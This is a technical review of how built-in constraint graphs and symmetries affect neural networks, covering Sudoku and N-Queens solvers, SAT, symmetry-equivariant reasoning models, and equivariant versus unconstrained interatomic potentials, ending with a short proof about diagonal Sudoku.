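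TRMP has three nested loops. In the innermost loop, the cells exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds and update their memories, while each cell's current answer stays the same. The second loop uses the memories to revise the answers, then starts another cycle of rounds. In the third loop, after several cycles, training compares the answers with the solution, adjusts the weights and continues with the same puzzle. In the main version without search, eight cycles of 12 rounds give 96 rounds per adjustment. A learned stopping rule combines confidence scores from all the cells, and one low score is enough to keep the computation going.

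Tracing errors back through all 96 rounds would require storing every intermediate state, and this use of memory limited the depth of older message-passing networks. TRMP instead uses a *truncated gradient*, which traces errors back through only the last two cycles, or 24 rounds, and treats the result of the earlier rounds as a fixed starting point. Training therefore loses the information about how earlier messages, passed on from cell to cell, affected the answer.

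How much this loss matters depends on how the designer draws the graph. Salvatori and colleagues tried two versions, a *peer graph* and a *factor graph*. The peer graph is the constraint graph with its 810 edges. The factor graph adds a node for each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and connects each cell only to its own row, column and box, using 243 edges. A message between two cells in the same row therefore takes two rounds instead of one, and a message between the most distant cells takes four instead of two.

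In return, the node for a row receives messages from all nine of its cells, so it can detect when only one of them can still hold a 7. This is much harder in the peer graph, where a cell pools the messages from its 20 peers and nothing marks which came from its row, column or box.

Both graphs encode the same rules, but one can be easier to learn from than the other. With the full gradient, both lead to about 99% on Sudoku-Extreme with 16,000 parameters. When the gradient was truncated so that training traced errors back through only five rounds, networks of this size averaged 97.5% with the peer graph and 85.3% with the factor graph. With ten rounds, the averages were 98.3% and 95.7%.

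A 16,000-parameter network is a fiftieth the size of the best transformers and trains in about ten minutes on one H100 graphics processor or nine hours on ordinary processors. However, the 99% result relies partly on search. A program around the network keeps a list of candidates for each cell, deletes those the network rates as unlikely, and then fills one undecided cell with a digit sampled from the network's predictions. If it reaches a contradiction, it starts again from the original puzzle. The tests ran 64 such attempts in parallel. Without the candidate lists, a 32,000-parameter network solved 98.7% of the puzzles in a single attempt. It solved 99.9% when it made 64 attempts with random noise and returned the one with the highest confidence.

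To isolate the effect of the training method, Salvatori and colleagues also trained a recurrent relational network with the same graph and 32,000 parameters using the older method of tracing errors back through every round. It solved 13.2% of Sudoku-Extreme. On 30×30 mazes with a single correct path, it solved 5.8%, against 99.9% for TRMP. These results are compatible with the older score of 96.6%, which came from a network with about 201,000 parameters, trained on 180 times as many puzzles and tested on a different set.

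| Network | Constraint graph built in | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | no | 27 million | 55.0% |
| TRM with attention | no | 7 million | 74.7% |
| TRM with mixing layer | no | 5 million | 87.4% |
| Recurrent relational network, retrained | yes | 32,000 | 13.2% |
| TRMP, single attempt | yes | 32,000 | 98.7% |
| TRMP with candidate lists | yes | 24,000 | 99.1% |

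All six networks were trained on 1,000 puzzles. HRM and both versions of TRM were tested on the full test set, and the other three on 1,000 puzzles from it.

TRMP's accuracy also depends heavily on the training method. Salvatori and colleagues kept the peer graph, the number of parameters and the 27 rounds per adjustment the same, and varied only how many rounds back training traced the errors. Accuracy on validation puzzles was 15.8% with three rounds, 41.4% with 18 and 87.2% with all 27. Running more untraced rounds also raised accuracy. With errors traced through 24 rounds, a network that ran 96 rounds in total reached 89.6%, compared with 61.2% for one that ran 48.

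The graph's contribution is harder to determine. With 32,000 parameters, TRMP did better than a looped transformer that used candidate lists but had no graph. It also did better than a version of that transformer in which each cell could attend only to its peers, so access to the graph can't explain the whole advantage. A looped model that treats the digits as interchangeable reached 41.1%. When Salvatori and colleagues cut these baselines to 16,000 parameters, none solved more than 20%. Since transformers with 800,000 parameters learn the puzzle, the graph seems to make up for a lack of parameters if the training method can use it.

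### Larger boards and other constraint problems

A mixing layer for 81 cells can't process a board with 100. But TRMP's functions don't depend on the number of nodes, so a trained network can run on a larger graph without changes. Testing a trained model on a new kind or size of problem without further training is called *zero-shot transfer*.

Salvatori and colleagues tested this on N-Queens, where the solver has to complete an N×N chessboard with N queens so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. They used the factor graph because each square lies on four lines on a board of any size, while its number of peers grows with the board. The networks had 16,000 parameters and trained on 10×10 boards with one to three queens already in place. On 16×16 boards, the best configuration solved 63% on average, though the results varied widely. Recurrent relational networks with the same graph solved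 2% when trained with 64 rounds and 26% when trained with 128. Training the old way with 256 rounds didn't fit on one graphics processor. One TRMP configuration was nearly perfect on boards up to 20×20 when it made many noisy attempts and an outside program picked out a valid board.

The second test was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of making a logical formula true by choosing true or false for each variable. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", and every clause has to be true. Variables replace cells and clauses replace rows, with one type of edge for plain variables and another for negated ones. Salvatori and colleagues trained on random formulas with 40 to 200 variables and tested on formulas with 200 to 300, with three terms per clause. A single attempt solved 17.7% of the test formulas, compared with 11.3% for NeuroSAT, an earlier message-passing solver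 with more than six times as many parameters. Choosing the most confident of 64 attempts raised the 17.7% to 44.8%.

Candidate lists solved 76.1% of formulas of the size used in training, but only 29.5% of the larger ones. So although the graph lets a network run on larger problems, it doesn't guarantee that the procedure the network learned will still work on them.

### Providing the procedure as well as the relations

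A designer can also build in part of the solving procedure. In *What must be built in?*, Gao and Huang (2026) varied how much of the procedure they provided for 4×4 Sudoku, which has only 288 solved grids. Every 4×4 puzzle with a unique solution can be solved by repeatedly filling in the cells that have only one candidate left. Gao and Huang call each round a wave, and their puzzles take one to five waves.

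Their main networks use spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as biological neurons do. A network reads the whole board as 64 yes/no values, one for each digit in each cell, and has to learn which cells restrict each other. The researchers then added one or both of two kinds of help. The first was an external loop that writes the network's confident answers onto the board and runs the network again. The second was training on single waves, so that the network learns which cells to fill next instead of the whole solution. They tested on puzzles from 58 solved grids held out of training.

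| Help provided | Spiking network | Non-spiking network |
|---|---|---|
| External loop and single-wave training | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| External loop only | 69.1% | 76.1% |
| Single-wave training only | 69.4% | 92.6% |
| Neither | 55.8% | 73.2% |

The networks without an external loop in this table can also compute in several steps, because their internal connections feed their state back into them. For spiking networks, removing either kind of help lowers performance by about 30 points. Non-spiking networks with clean input do nearly as well without the external loop as long as they train on single waves, and most of the remaining gap is on puzzles that need four or five waves. A designer therefore has to provide less when the network learns the rest well.

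Without help, the networks relied heavily on memory. A network that learns whole solutions can do well by recognising the grid. The spiking network in the bottom row solved 90.5% of new puzzles whose solved grids had appeared in training, but only 55.8% of those with unfamiliar grids. With both kinds of help, it solved 99.2% and 98.7%. A network that learns one wave can apply it to any board, so it doesn't need to recognise the grid.

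Gao and Huang also built a solver that receives the relations directly. For each candidate, a module with 353 parameters receives the contents of the cell and its seven peers and decides whether to eliminate the digit. A second module fills in cells with one candidate left. This solver was nearly perfect after training on 1,000 puzzles. The spiking network that had both kinds of help but had to learn which cells were peers solved 26.4% after training on 1,000 puzzles, 73.5% after 4,000 and 99.2% after 16,000.

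Not all of this saving comes from the wiring, because the designer also split each wave into two separately trained parts. Sharing one small module everywhere saves so much data because the elimination module receives only 95 different inputs, all of which occur in the first 1,000 puzzles.

### What the graph leaves out

Komissarov (2026), in *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, measured the effect of the graph separately from other design choices. The base model was a looped transformer with candidate lists, trained on 6×6 Sudoku. One version had learned tables indexed by each cell's position. In another, attention between two cells included a learned adjustment for whether they shared a row, column or box. These adjustments started at zero, and any cell could still attend to any other, so the network was given the relations but had to learn how much to use them.

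After 5,000 training steps, the network with the graph solved 99.4% of the test puzzles on average over three runs, and the network with position tables solved none. Giving the network each cell's coordinates without the graph didn't help either. With three times as many steps, the network with position tables solved 16.1% of the puzzles, and with ten times as many it solved an average of 37.2%.

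Komissarov concludes that the graph improves optimisation and sample efficiency, not capacity. The results show that a network with position tables can learn at least part of the task, but not that it would catch up, since it was still more than 60 points behind after ten times the training. All these runs used the same 1,020 training puzzles, so they measure the training time the graph saves more directly than the number of examples it saves.

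The graph alone was not enough for the network to solve 9×9 puzzles with 25 givens. Over three training runs, it solved 0, 0 and 1 of 180 test puzzles. When Komissarov relabelled the digits at random each time a puzzle came up in training, and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 96.5%.

The reason was that these networks fill in almost the whole grid in their first pass. The program around the network can try a digit, notice a conflict and start again, but if the first pass deletes a correct digit from a cell's candidates, nothing can restore it. On harder 6×6 puzzles with 14 givens, one network solved 137 of 180. The first pass had deleted a correct digit in all 43 failures and in none of the successes. Adding a proper backtracking search avoided a lot of wasted computation but solved no additional puzzles.

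The wrong deletions mostly depended on which digits were involved. Komissarov ran the same trained network on eight copies of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, translated the results back, and kept every candidate that survived in at least one copy. This raised accuracy on the harder puzzles from 76.1% to 100% without any retraining. The network had learned to treat particular digits differently, which a graph of cells doesn't prevent.

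The two kinds of knowledge can also depend on each other. In a comparison on 6×6 puzzles with 5,000 training steps, relabelling digits raised a network with the graph from 98.9% to 100%, but lowered an earlier network with position tables from 49.4% to zero. The earlier network may have needed more training, because it had to learn the relations between cells while the digits kept changing.

### What Sudoku scores can show

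Ordinary programs can solve these puzzles without a neural network. Komissarov timed a backtracking program on the test sets above, and its median time per puzzle ranged from 0.017 to 0.21 milliseconds across the sets. Gao and Huang show that always filling the cell with the fewest legal digits is enough to solve 4×4 puzzles. Palm and colleagues concede that hand-written solvers are better in every respect except that they can't be trained together with another network, such as one that reads the digits from a photograph.

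Sudoku is useful for comparing learners because its rules are fully known. Researchers can provide or withhold each relation, generate as many puzzles as they like and check every answer. Sudoku is also close to a best case for built-in constraints, because the designer can correctly list every pair of cells that must differ. Researchers can use the scores to judge how much a correct graph can help, but not how often designers of other systems will have one.

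Small boards also make it easy to mistake memorisation for reasoning. In Komissarov's 4×4 data, 298 of the 300 test solutions also appear in the training set. On 6×6 boards, every test solution is a training solution with its digits relabelled or its rows and columns rearranged, however the data is split. The 9×9 sets have no such overlap, so the rise to 96.5% is better evidence of generalisation than any of the 6×6 results.

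Sudoku puzzles come with clues, and the clues matter a great deal. Komissarov trained the same kind of network, with the graph supplied, to colour the 40 nodes of a random graph with three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. No node started with a colour. On the sparsest graphs, where a node has three neighbours on average, the network solved at most 36.2% in the main series. With 3.5 neighbours or more, it solved none, while a backtracking program typically needed about a millisecond.

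Part of this failure comes from the training method, which teaches the network to delete candidates that appear in no solution. In a blank colouring problem, swapping two colours throughout a valid solution gives another valid solution, so every colour is possible at every node and there is nothing to delete. In Sudoku, the given digits break this symmetry before the network starts.

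## Building in symmetry, or learning it from data

Even with the constraint graph, Komissarov's networks learned to treat some digits differently from others. A designer can counter this by relabelling the digits at random during training, as Komissarov did, or by building layers that treat all digits alike from the start. Researchers who model molecules face the same choice over rotations, and have compared the two options across a wide range of data and computing power.

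### One set of weights for all nine digits

Suppose a layer takes nine scores for a cell, x₁ to x₉, one for each digit, and returns nine new scores. An ordinary linear layer makes each new score a weighted sum of all nine old ones, which takes 9×9 = 81 weights. For the layer to be equivariant, swapping two digits before the layer must have the same effect as swapping them after it. The weight from 3 to itself must then equal the weight from 7 to itself, and the weight from 3 to 7 must equal the weight from any digit to any other. Only two free weights remain:

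yₖ = a·xₖ + b·Σⱼ xⱼ,

where the sum runs over the eight digits other than k. With a positive a and a negative b, for example, a high score for one digit lowers the scores of the other eight. Training sets a and b, but no values of a and b favour the 3 over the 7. A stack of such layers is also equivariant, because each layer passes the swap on to the next.

HRM and TRM, the looped models without a constraint graph, break this symmetry in both their input and their output. Each digit has its own *embedding*, a learned list of numbers that represents it, and the output layer has separate weights for each digit. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) replaces both with shared ones. Its model, SE-RRM, keeps a separate state for each combination of a cell and a digit, such as "7 in the top left cell". If the puzzle gives that digit in that cell,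 the state starts from a learned embedding that all nine digits share; otherwise it starts from zeros. Only the symbol for an empty cell has its own embedding.

Each layer first applies attention across the cells, so that the 81 states for a digit such as 7 exchange information. It then applies attention across the digits, so that the nine states in each cell exchange information. Finally, a small network processes each state separately. Every step uses the same weights for all nine digits, as does the output function, which turns each state into one score. Swapping the 1s and 2s in a puzzle therefore swaps their states at the start and at every later step, and swaps the 1s and 2s in the answer, whatever the weights are.

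With I cells and K symbols, the extra states increase attention's computation from the order of I² operations per layer to the order of I²K + K²I. For Sudoku, which has nine digits and an empty-cell symbol, that is about eleven times as many operations. SE-RRM partly offsets this by having only 2 million parameters, fewer than a third as many as TRM. On a problem with far more symbols than positions, the K²I term could make the design impractical.

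### New grid sizes, colours and mazes

Freinschlag and colleagues trained all three models on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, with 1,000 shuffled copies of each, and tested them on other grid sizes without further training. They used the version of TRM with attention, because the mixing layer can't handle other grid sizes.

| Grid | Solved by HRM | Solved by TRM | Solved by SE-RRM | Empty cells SE-RRM filled correctly |
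|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0% | 0% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| 9×9 (as in training) | 63.5% | 71.9% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| 16×16 | cannot run | cannot run | 0% | 52.0% |
| 25×25 | cannot run | cannot run | 0% | 31.5% |

HRM and TRM have no embeddings for digits above 9, so they cannot run on the larger grids. SE-RRM can, because a new digit starts from the shared embedding. It completed none of the larger puzzles, but it did much better than guessing, which would fill about 6% of the empty cells correctly on a 16×16 grid and 4% on a 25×25 grid.

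The 4×4 result is harder to credit to the symmetry alone. HRM and TRM have embeddings for the digits 1 to 4, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain why they solved nothing. SE-RRM also encodes each cell's row and column separately, while HRM and TRM encode its position in a single sequence of cells. The cell directly below another is nine places later in that sequence on a 9×9 grid but four places later on a 4×4 grid, so a relation that HRM or TRM learned on the larger grid may not fit the smaller one. On 9×9 puzzles, SE-RRM did only slightly worse when the researchers gave each digit its own embedding and changed nothing else. The other layers still shared their weights across digits, and training could make up for much of the difference.

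On ARC-AGI, the built-in symmetry mostly replaced augmentation. These visual puzzles require the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. TRM trained on about 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle, including copies with the colours exchanged. SE-RRM trained on eight copies, the rotations and reflections of the grid. With two attempts per puzzle, SE-RRM solved 45.3% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.1% of the harder ARC-AGI-2, compared with 44.6% and 7.8% for TRM. These differences are well within the margin of error. When Freinschlag and colleagues gave TRM the same settings as SE-RRM, its score on ARC-AGI-1 fell to 32.3%, and adding the symmetry raised it to 45.3%.

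Colours in ARC-AGI are not always interchangeable, since a rule may turn every red square blue. SE-RRM therefore makes interchangeability a soft constraint. It has a learned embedding for each puzzle, which starts out the same for all colours but can become different for each one during training.

Walls and exits in a maze aren't interchangeable, so Freinschlag and colleagues switched the symmetry off and gave each symbol its own embedding. SE-RRM then solved 88.8% of 30×30 mazes, compared with 85.3% for TRM. It did worse with the symmetry on. Since SE-RRM beat TRM without the symmetry, its layout must have some other advantage, which may also contribute to its Sudoku scores.

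### Measuring a learned symmetry

A network without a built-in symmetry can still learn to approximate it. For digits, this is easy to check by relabeling those in a puzzle, having the network solve it, translating the answer back and comparing it with the network's answer to the original. Rotations and shifts come in a continuous range, so a test on a few of them can miss errors. For example, shifting a photograph by whole pixels doesn't reveal errors that appear only when it moves by half a pixel.

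Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how quickly the output goes wrong as a transformation begins. Let gₜ be a transformation of size t, such as a rotation by the angle t, and let gₜ⁻¹ be its reverse. The Lie derivative of a function f at an input x is

Lf(x) = d/dt [gₜ⁻¹·f(gₜ·x)] at t = 0.

If f is equivariant, the expression in brackets equals f(x) for every t, so the derivative is zero. For example, suppose the value of f(x, y) = x² + y² + cx should stay the same when the point (x, y) rotates around the origin. Rotation doesn't change x² + y², the squared distance from the origin, so the derivative comes only from cx and equals −cy. Gruver and colleagues average the squared size of the derivative over the data and divide by the number of outputs. Here that gives c² times the average of y², which training can reduce by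 moving c toward zero.

Among hundreds of trained image classifiers, larger and more accurate networks tended to have smaller errors on this measure, whatever their architecture. After training, transformers were often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks, whose layers are supposed to guarantee that property.

Because the Lie derivative follows the chain rule, the researchers could trace the equivariance error to individual layers. In convolutional networks, much of it came from layers that shrink the image or apply a nonlinear function to each pixel. These layers can produce detail too fine for the pixel grid, which then appears as false coarse detail and moves by the wrong amount when the image shifts. A symmetry built into a network's design may therefore hold only approximately when the network runs. The measure covers only small transformations, and the link between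 equivariance and accuracy is a correlation that could arise because better training improves both.

### Which symmetries augmentation can teach

An *interatomic potential* is a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. Chemists use it in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The energy is invariant, meaning it stays the same, when all the atoms move or rotate together, when their arrangement is mirrored, and when two atoms of the same element trade places. The forces are equivariant under rotation, meaning they rotate with the atoms.

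Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimated how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry. They assumed that a potential can change substantially when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre), so the copies must cover the possible positions at that spacing.

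| Symmetry | What the copies have to cover | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | the structure and its mirror image | 2 |
| Rotation | a sphere of radius 4 Å | about 20,000 |
| Translation in a repeating crystal cell | a cube with 10 Å sides | about 1 million |
| Permutation | all orders of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, about 2.7×10³² |
| Translation in open space | unlimited space | no finite number |

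For rotations, Bigi and colleagues considered the farthest atom with a significant effect, which they placed 4 Å from the centre. A rotation can take it anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π×4² ≈ 200 Å², or about 20,000 patches measuring 0.1 by 0.1 Å. Including the remaining turn around the axis through that atom multiplies the number by about 250, which gives 5 million rotations, still tiny compared with 30!.

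In practice, a network may need far fewer copies, because it can generalise between nearby orientations. Large datasets also contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations, which provides some of this variation without augmentation. Teaching a network that nine digits are interchangeable takes at most 9! = 362,880 copies, which is closer to the number needed for rotations than to the number needed for permutations of atoms.

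These numbers help explain why nearly all modern potentials build in permutations and translations. They sum the messages from neighbouring atoms, so the order doesn't matter, and they use only the atoms' relative positions. Both take little computation. Researchers disagree about whether to build in rotations, because a network can learn them from a lot of data, while the operations that build them in are often complicated and slow.

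### Similar transformers with and without built-in rotations

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the advantage of built-in rotational symmetry disappears with enough data and computation. The developers of some prominent scientific models, including the protein model AlphaFold 3, had already dropped this built-in symmetry. The networks in the study predict how three to ten solid objects move and collide. They take in the surface of each object as a mesh of triangles at two moments and predict where the corners of the triangles will be at a third.

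The baseline was a standard transformer. The equivariant network, called the Geometric Algebra Transformer, has a similar layout but does part of its computation with lists of 16 numbers that can represent points, directions and rotations. When the scene rotates, these lists change to match. Both networks treat the triangles as an unordered set and move each object as a rigid body, so the baseline has some built-in constraints too.

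The researchers trained networks with budgets of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic steps of arithmetic. They then fitted a formula for the lowest loss that each architecture can reach with a budget of C:

baseline loss = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant loss = 0.14 / C^0.236

The exponent determines how fast the loss falls as the budget grows. The equivariant network's loss was about half the baseline's at every budget. Its exponent is slightly smaller, and if the formulas held indefinitely, the two curves would meet near 10²⁷ FLOPs. But the 95% confidence intervals for the exponents, 0.213 to 0.284 for the baseline and 0.212 to 0.267 for the equivariant network, overlap almost completely, so the results are also compatible with a constant ratio between the losses.

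At an exponent of 0.268, halving the loss takes about 13 times as much computation, so the equivariant network's advantage is equivalent to roughly a 13-fold increase in computation. However, this assumes that both networks use the hardware equally well. The equivariant program consisted of many small operations that left the graphics processors partly idle, and two models with the same number of FLOPs could differ up to tenfold in training time. Most of the advantage could disappear unless programmers optimise the equivariant network.

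Brehmer and colleagues also fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the amount of distinct training data by five orders of magnitude. The less data there was, the further the baseline fell behind the equivariant network. Data augmentation closed this gap when training ran for thousands of *epochs*, or passes through the training data. When data were plentiful enough that training used each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept its lead.

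### A gap that grows with scale

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a larger advantage for equivariance. They trained four kinds of message-passing potentials on 34 million structures of electrically neutral molecules, using each structure once. All four build in permutation and translation symmetry but handle rotations differently.

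In the unconstrained network, the message between two atoms depends directly on the vector from one to the other, so it can change when the molecule turns on its side. EGNN computes messages from lengths only and uses them to scale vectors:

vᵢ ← vᵢ + (1/n)·Σⱼ φ(mᵢⱼ)·(vⱼ − vᵢ).

Here vᵢ is a vector for atom i, the sum runs over its n neighbours, mᵢⱼ is a message and φ is a learned function that returns a single number. The full network uses several vectors per atom. Rotating the molecule rotates every difference vⱼ − vᵢ and leaves every length unchanged, so the new vector rotates too. Training can change φ in any way without breaking the symmetry, as with the two weights for nine digits.

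GemNet-OC uses only quantities that rotation doesn't change, including distances and the angles among up to four atoms. eSEN describes finer angular patterns around an atom with lists of numbers, which change under rotation according to fixed rules. The *order* of a list determines how fine its pattern is.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted power laws describing how loss falls as data, parameters or compute increases. The last column of the table follows from the exponent for compute.

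| Network | Exponent for data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for computation | Computation needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 | about 130 times as much |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | about 55 times as much |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 | about 15 times as much |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 | about 6 times as much |

Because the scaling exponents differ, the ratio between the networks' losses grows with compute. On the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's loss is 2.4 times eSEN's at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 4.4 times at 10¹⁷. Scaling also improved from unconstrained to higher-order networks when the researchers measured training time on identical hardware instead of FLOPs.

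They also tried to give the unconstrained network the benefit of symmetry without changing its architecture. They added a penalty to the loss, computed from the network's errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The exponent for data rose slightly, the one for parameters fell, and the one for computation stayed the same. The copies made each training step take six times as much computation, so the network did worse for the same total computation. Averaging a trained network's predictions over many rotations lowered the loss a little but didn't change the exponent, and using more than 32 rotations hardly helped further.

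In another test, the networks trained for 100 epochs on 1% of the data. The unconstrained network overfitted, learning the training examples too closely to keep improving on new ones. Augmentation restored its earlier exponent of about 0.14, but eSEN also kept its better exponent, and the gap continued to grow. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave fundamental symmetries for the model to learn, especially at large scale.

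### Unconstrained potentials that match equivariant ones

Bigi and colleagues came to a very different conclusion with PET, a network that builds in permutation and translation symmetry but learns rotational symmetry from randomly rotated training examples. In each layer, a transformer processes the connections between an atom and its neighbours. The largest version of PET has 730 million parameters.

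Matbench Discovery is a benchmark that includes predicting which crystals are stable. On its F1 measure, which balances missed stable crystals against false alarms, PET scored 0.924 and eSEN scored 0.925. PET's error on thermal conductivity was 0.119, compared with 0.170 for eSEN and 0.125 for NequIP, another equivariant potential. PET's predicted crystal geometries deviated from the quantum-mechanical ones by 0.060, compared with 0.061 for eSEN.

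These PET scores come from averaging predictions over a set of rotations. Without averaging, the deviation in geometry rose from 0.060 to 0.070, while the error for thermal conductivity stayed the same. Learned symmetry was therefore good enough for some tasks, and averaging improved the others but required running the network several times.

On SPICE, which includes drug-like molecules and short protein fragments, the comparison between PET and eSEN depended on model size. A small PET with 14 million parameters had larger force errors than a small eSEN on six of the seven groups of test molecules. With 190 million parameters, PET had smaller force errors than the larger eSEN on five of the seven groups and smaller energy errors on all of them. On the PubChem group, its energy error was 0.09 millielectronvolts per atom, compared with 0.15 for eSEN. The paired models differ in parameter count,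 but the results give no sign that an unconstrained network falls further behind as it grows.

PET needed more passes through the data. It trained on SPICE for 300 epochs, three times as many as eSEN. The 730-million-parameter version trained for ten epochs on OMat24, a large collection of materials, then for five more with forces derived from the energy, and then for one epoch on further data. Bigi and colleagues attribute the longer training to the need to learn symmetries from examples.

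A network without built-in symmetries may have to learn them only once. Fine-tuning a version pretrained on the OMat24 dataset took 30 to 100 epochs on a dataset less than a thousandth the size, whereas training from scratch took 700 or more. Fine-tuning also roughly halved the error.

Approximate symmetry can also change the outcome of a simulation. Titanium has a cube-like structure that is unstable at low temperatures but so symmetrical that all the forces cancel. With an equivariant potential, a simulated crystal stays in this structure indefinitely. PET's small errors push it into a more stable arrangement. Bigi and colleagues regard this as mostly harmless and sometimes useful. But when they let PET relax 256,963 crystals, a standard program detected the original symmetry in only 70% of them at its default tolerance of 0.01 Å, and in 88% at 0.1 Å. Automated procedures that depend on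 the detected symmetry would need the looser setting.

### Why the two studies disagree

eSEN is the strongest network in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's comparison and one of PET's closest rivals in Bigi and colleagues' benchmarks. The studies therefore disagree mainly about how good a network without built-in rotations can be, and the likeliest reason is that they chose different ones.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic design in which each message depends on only two atoms. It performed worse with many layers, so they limited it to five. In PET, all the connections around an atom can influence each other within one layer. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a plain transformer that received raw coordinates and did not group atoms into neighbourhoods, and it soon stopped learning. PET also consists largely of transformers, but it applies them within neighbourhoods and to relative positions. How well a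 network learns rotations may therefore depend on what else the designer has built in.

The exponents also seem to depend on more than symmetry. GemNet-OC and EGNN both respect rotations exactly, yet GemNet-OC's exponent for computation is about one and a half times as large. Raising the highest order in eSEN from 2 to 4 also improved its exponent, although both versions are equivariant. In each case, the better network describes the geometry in more detail. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that rotations account for only three of the roughly 3n numbers that describe n atoms, so removing them is unlikely to explain such large changes. Brehmer and colleagues kept their two architectures as similar as possible and found compatible exponents, though on a different task. Training PET on Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecules, over the same range of budgets, would directly test whether the more detailed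 description, rather than exact symmetry, improves the exponent.

The number of epochs probably matters less. Bigi and colleagues trained for up to 300 epochs and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh mostly for one, but the basic network also trailed eSEN in the latter pair's 100-epoch test. That test isn't conclusive, because 100 passes through 1% of the data are the same amount of training as one pass through all of it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not train the unconstrained network for many epochs on the full dataset.

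The amount of computation doesn't explain the disagreement either, since Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same trend in FLOPs and in training time. Bigi and colleagues' evidence for PET is weaker on training computation than on accuracy. They estimate that PET and eSEN needed about the same computation to train on SPICE, but they inferred this from how fast the finished models run, because eSEN's training times were not available.

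The difference in scale makes the disagreement more puzzling. The largest unconstrained network in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study had 79 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the largest PET, and took about 4×10¹⁷ FLOPs to train by their formula. If their exponents held for every network without built-in rotational symmetry, PET, at its much larger scale, should have been far behind eSEN. It was not, so the exponents describe particular architectures rather than unconstrained networks in general.

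They may also be specific to the data used. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) notes that equivariant potentials typically need less data, but that most earlier studies varied only the number of training structures, not how researchers selected them or which test set they used. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh repeated part of their comparison on a more varied dataset that included electrolytes, metal complexes and biomolecules. eSEN again had a clearly better exponent than the unconstrained network, but they caution that the exponents may change with the dataset.

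Speed comparisons can go out of date even faster. Tensor products, which combine directional information from neighbouring atoms, take up much of the computing time in many equivariant potentials. *BranchIP* (Zichi, Harari and colleagues, 2026) added small networks that learn which pairs of atoms need no further tensor products. This made an equivariant potential 1.6 to 2.4 times faster in simulations of a platinum catalyst and a proton-conducting solid, with a limited loss of accuracy, and kept the rotational symmetry exact. Bigi and colleagues found that unconstrained potentials can run more efficiently than equivariant ones, but expect that further tuning and better software could shift the balance in either direction.

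## Why a network fails on a rule it cannot represent

The disagreement over rotations was about efficiency, since a molecule's energy doesn't depend on its orientation. But when a built-in constraint is false, the network cannot represent the correct function.

### A proof with two small puzzles

In 4×4 Sudoku, every row, column and 2×2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4. This example adds the rule that both diagonals must contain them too. The solver is a message-passing network whose 56 edges connect only cells that share a row, column or box. It applies the same functions at every cell and receives no information about where a cell is. The following proof that it fails is original to this report.

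Rows 1 and 2 run through the same boxes. Swapping them leaves the graph unchanged, because any two cells that shared a row, column or box still share one. If the network is given a puzzle and a copy with these rows swapped, each cell in the copy starts in the same state as its counterpart in the original, and its peers start in the same states as the counterpart's peers. The cell therefore receives the same messages, and the shared update function gives it the same new state. This holds after every round, so the network's answers to the two puzzles are the same except that the first two rows are swapped.

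| Row | Puzzle A | Solution of A | Puzzle B | Solution of B | Solution of A with rows 1 and 2 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 3 · · · | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 |
| 2 | 3 · · · | 3 4 1 2 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |
| 3 | · · · · | 4 3 2 1 | · · · · | 2 1 4 3 | 4 3 2 1 |
| 4 | · · · · | 2 1 4 3 | · · · · | 4 3 2 1 | 2 1 4 3 |

Each puzzle has exactly one solution. In puzzle A, the 3 in row 2 leaves only a 4 for the cell beside it, so one diagonal starts with 1 and 4 and still needs a 2 and a 3. Column 3 already contains a 3, so the 2 goes in row 3 and the 3 in row 4. The other cells can be filled in the same way.

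If the network solves puzzle A, its answer to puzzle B must be the grid in the last column. Every row, column and box of that grid is correct, but its diagonals repeat digits (3, 2, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 3, 2). The network therefore cannot solve both puzzles. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, the number of rounds or the training data, so a larger network trained on more examples fails too.

Random choices don't help either. A solver that starts from random noise or samples digits is as likely to produce the faulty grid on puzzle B as it is to solve puzzle A, so its chances of solving the two puzzles add up to at most 100%.

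The same thing happens on larger boards and with other clues. Swapping the top two rows of a correct diagonal grid always breaks the diagonal rule, because the swap replaces two digits on a diagonal with two different digits from the same box, and both of these already appear elsewhere on that diagonal. So whenever a diagonal puzzle and its row-swapped copy both have exactly one solution, the network gets at least one of them wrong.

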